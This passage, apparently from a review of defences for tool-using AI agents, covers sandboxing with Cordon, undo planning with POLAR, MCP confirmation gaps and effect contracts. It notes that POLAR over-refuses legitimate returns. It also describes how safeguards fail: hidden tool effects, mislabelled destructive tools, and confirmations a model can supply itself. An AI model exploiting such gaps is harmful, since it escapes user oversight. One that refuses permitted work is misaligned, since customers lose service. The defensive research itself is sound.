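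Cordon can also catch effects that a description leaves out. In another example, an agent runs a helper command that looks routine but adds data to the settings for remote login. Cordon runs the command on the copy, detects the change and discards it. This works without a warning in the documentation because Cordon checks what the command did to the files.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks with a harmful effect. It kept the effect from becoming permanent in all 45, while adapted versions of existing defences did so in 14. The researchers built these tasks around risks that span several steps, so the comparison favours Cordon. On two sets of harmless tasks, Cordon made no clear difference to the agent's success rate. After a failed step, resetting a project with Git typically left 73 differences from the original files, while Cordon left none.

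Outside the user's machine, Cordon again depends on declarations, which must list what each tool reads and writes, its other effects and the approval it requires. Chen and colleagues state that tools with effects Cordon can't observe may fall outside its protection. If the weather tool's declaration listed only reading a forecast, Cordon would probably let the request through, and the profile would change on the remote server.

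### Whether an action can be undone

When a system can't hold an action back, it may still be able to reverse it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. An action is "compensable" if a further action can reach an acceptable result without restoring the original, such as a cancellation with a fee. They classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and rated 115 irreversible.

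MCP's annotations can't express these classes well. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the annotations of 481 tools into their own scale, the results differed from their ratings for 118 tools (24.5%). But those ratings are uncertain. AI helped draft them, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals. Most of the new ratings that differed were more cautious.

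Their undo tests are more informative, because they compared the results with what should have happened. They had an agent edit a file, added a later edit from someone else, and then restored the saved copy. In all eight tests, this erased the other person's work. In a database, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the start and end states would have passed.

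A description of how to reverse an effect can be as incomplete as a description of the effect. For an MCP tool that saves changes in Git, the researchers' own records give a command for undoing the save. The command worked in ordinary cases, but if the user was in the middle of merging two versions of a project, it lost Git's record of the unfinished merge.

POLAR tries to find the way back before a call runs. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, wrote a list for each type of work showing which tools can undo which others, under what conditions and at what loss. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR searches this list for a sequence of actions that would reverse it and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores w, the list's confidence in that entry. A partial one scores

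`w × (1 − loss)`

For example, a cancellation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855. An irreversible step scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its worst step, so one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of 0. POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They scored each task from 0 to 1 and compared each model's average scores with and without POLAR.

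| Type of work | Models that improved | Range of changes in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Shop | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

Only eight of the 18 combinations improved. The gains were largest for weaker models on airline tasks, perhaps because those models made more wrong changes and a refusal was more often right. On shop tasks, POLAR frequently blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but are also what customers ask for. POLAR doesn't account for whether the user wants the action, so it can't replace a judgment about whether the agent is authorized to take it.

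It is also unclear whether searching for a way back helped. In one variant, POLAR accepted only exact reversals, and the airline list has none, so it refused almost every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests, so refusing almost every change would explain the gain equally well. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

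POLAR's search also depends on its handwritten list. Kang and colleagues point out that if the list omits a call's irreversible effect but includes a way to undo its other effects, POLAR can approve the call. POLAR examines only calls that the list treats as changes, so it would never examine a weather lookup.

### Asking a person

The remaining option is to ask the user before every action that might do damage. Either the application that runs the agent or the server that provides the tool could ask. MCP lets a server send a question to the user through the application, but only if the application supports this. Yao and colleagues found that each often relies on the other to ask. The developer of one server for map software wrote that it skips confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

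They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. In this study, "destructive" covers deleting or overwriting data, sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. Of 168 tools that do ask the user by default, 130 can still run when the application can't pass the question on. In 100 of these, the model can supply the confirmation itself, and the other 30 run without confirmation.

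The researchers then paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, a call would run by default without any enforced approval from a person. They also calculated what would happen under other defaults:

| Default | Destructive pairs without enforced approval | Destructive pairs in which the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which someone asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
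| Current | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless a tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Passing servers' questions on to users would barely help, because most servers never send any. If tools did not run without an answer, most destructive calls would fail, including some the user had already approved in the application. The best of these options is for applications to prompt the user about every tool that isn't labelled read-only or non-destructive. The 5.4% that would remain are destructive tools wrongly labelled as one or the other. When the researchers included tools their search program had overlooked, the figure for all 41 applications and developer kits was at least 10.6%.

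These percentages describe combinations of software and don't reflect how often people use them. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the current figure from 60.7% to 47.5%. The last column covers only harmless tools that the search program flagged as possibly dangerous, for example because their names contain a word such as "send" or "delete", so it doesn't show the share of all harmless calls that would trigger a question.

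Asking more questions helps only if people read them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that the testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If that decline carried over to other applications, asking more often might prevent no more harm. Suppose agents make 100 unwanted destructive calls, spread evenly over the pairs in the study. At present, a person would be asked about roughly 35 of them and, with a refusal rate of 17%, would stop six. Under the stricter default, the person would be asked about roughly 94, but would stop only five if the extra questions lowered the refusal rate to 5%. This calculation is pessimistic, because many users would never reach 50 prompts in a session, but it shows that the number of approvals is a poor measure of safety.

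Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may pay more attention to a few larger decisions than to many small ones. A monitor could help by showing people only the calls it flags as doubtful. But a person who sees "get_weather, New York" has no more information about the tool than the monitor, and would almost certainly approve the call.

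### Effect contracts

Many of these measures depend on declarations, so there is a strong case for improving those declarations. An effect contract is a machine-readable declaration of what a tool needs, what it changes and how to reverse the change. Simple versions take little effort. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) presents a test environment where each tool has one of four labels (pure, read, write or destructive), one other flag and a pattern for the data it affects. A rule such as "ask before anything destructive" then applies equally to a calendar and a shop, even if the agent has never used either.

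A fuller contract could provide what the table of anomalies calls for, such as an ID for repeated requests, a way to check the outcome, and the cost and deadline for cancelling. MCP's developers are considering additions. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) counts five separate proposals for new annotations, and the project's list of drafts includes one for checks before a call runs. A cautious default is also useful. The agent system described in *L3M* (2026) treats an effect with no entry in the register as irreversible and unlimited.

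Tool authors may not write contracts unless they have to, so researchers have tried to produce them automatically. *Contract2Tool* (2026) describes a method that builds each tool's preconditions, effects and risk label from the available evidence. If that evidence is mainly the tool's description, the contract will omit the effects that the description omits.

Checking tool descriptions against code would help more. A registry could run a program like DCIChecker whenever a developer publishes a tool and reject descriptions that don't match the code. If developers had corrected every description that DCIChecker flagged, the estimated share of inconsistent descriptions in its sample would have fallen from about 13% to about 2%. The official registry would have to start collecting code and tool descriptions, and repeat the check with every update. It still couldn't confirm that a remote server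 runs the code its owner submitted.

The main objection is that a contract can be false, and software that relies on it then fails without warning. Atomix released irreversible actions when their labels were wrong, and the stricter approval rule would miss destructive tools labelled as safe. A detailed contract may also make a monitor more confident in a wrong answer. Trofimov and Novikov therefore recommend that contracts distinguish established properties from assumed or unknown ones. Contracts are also useless if nothing uses them, and *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports finding no earlier study of whether agents use MCP's hints.

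Enforcement largely answers this objection for effects that the user's system can block. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes that add-ons for agents declare the permissions they need, as phone apps do, and that the agent's software enforce those permissions at every call. Suppose the weather tool runs on the user's machine and declares that it contacts only the forecast service. If the declaration is false, the software blocks the report to the analytics company, and the tool's author learns that a permission is missing. Because the declaration limits what the tool can do, an omission makes the tool less capable instead of more dangerous. This also gives tool authors a reason to list everything, which ordinary descriptions don't.

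Enforcement works less well on the tool's remote server, where the user's software can't block anything. No contract can list every outside reaction, because the tool's author doesn't know who will see an action or what they will do. To cover some of the remaining harm, *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes a deposit, set aside in advance, that pays for damage when the possible loss has a known maximum. The supplier who bought materials for a withdrawn offer could be compensated this way if both sides had agreed on a limit. The proposal excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and physical damage, and requires a block or a person's approval before any such action.
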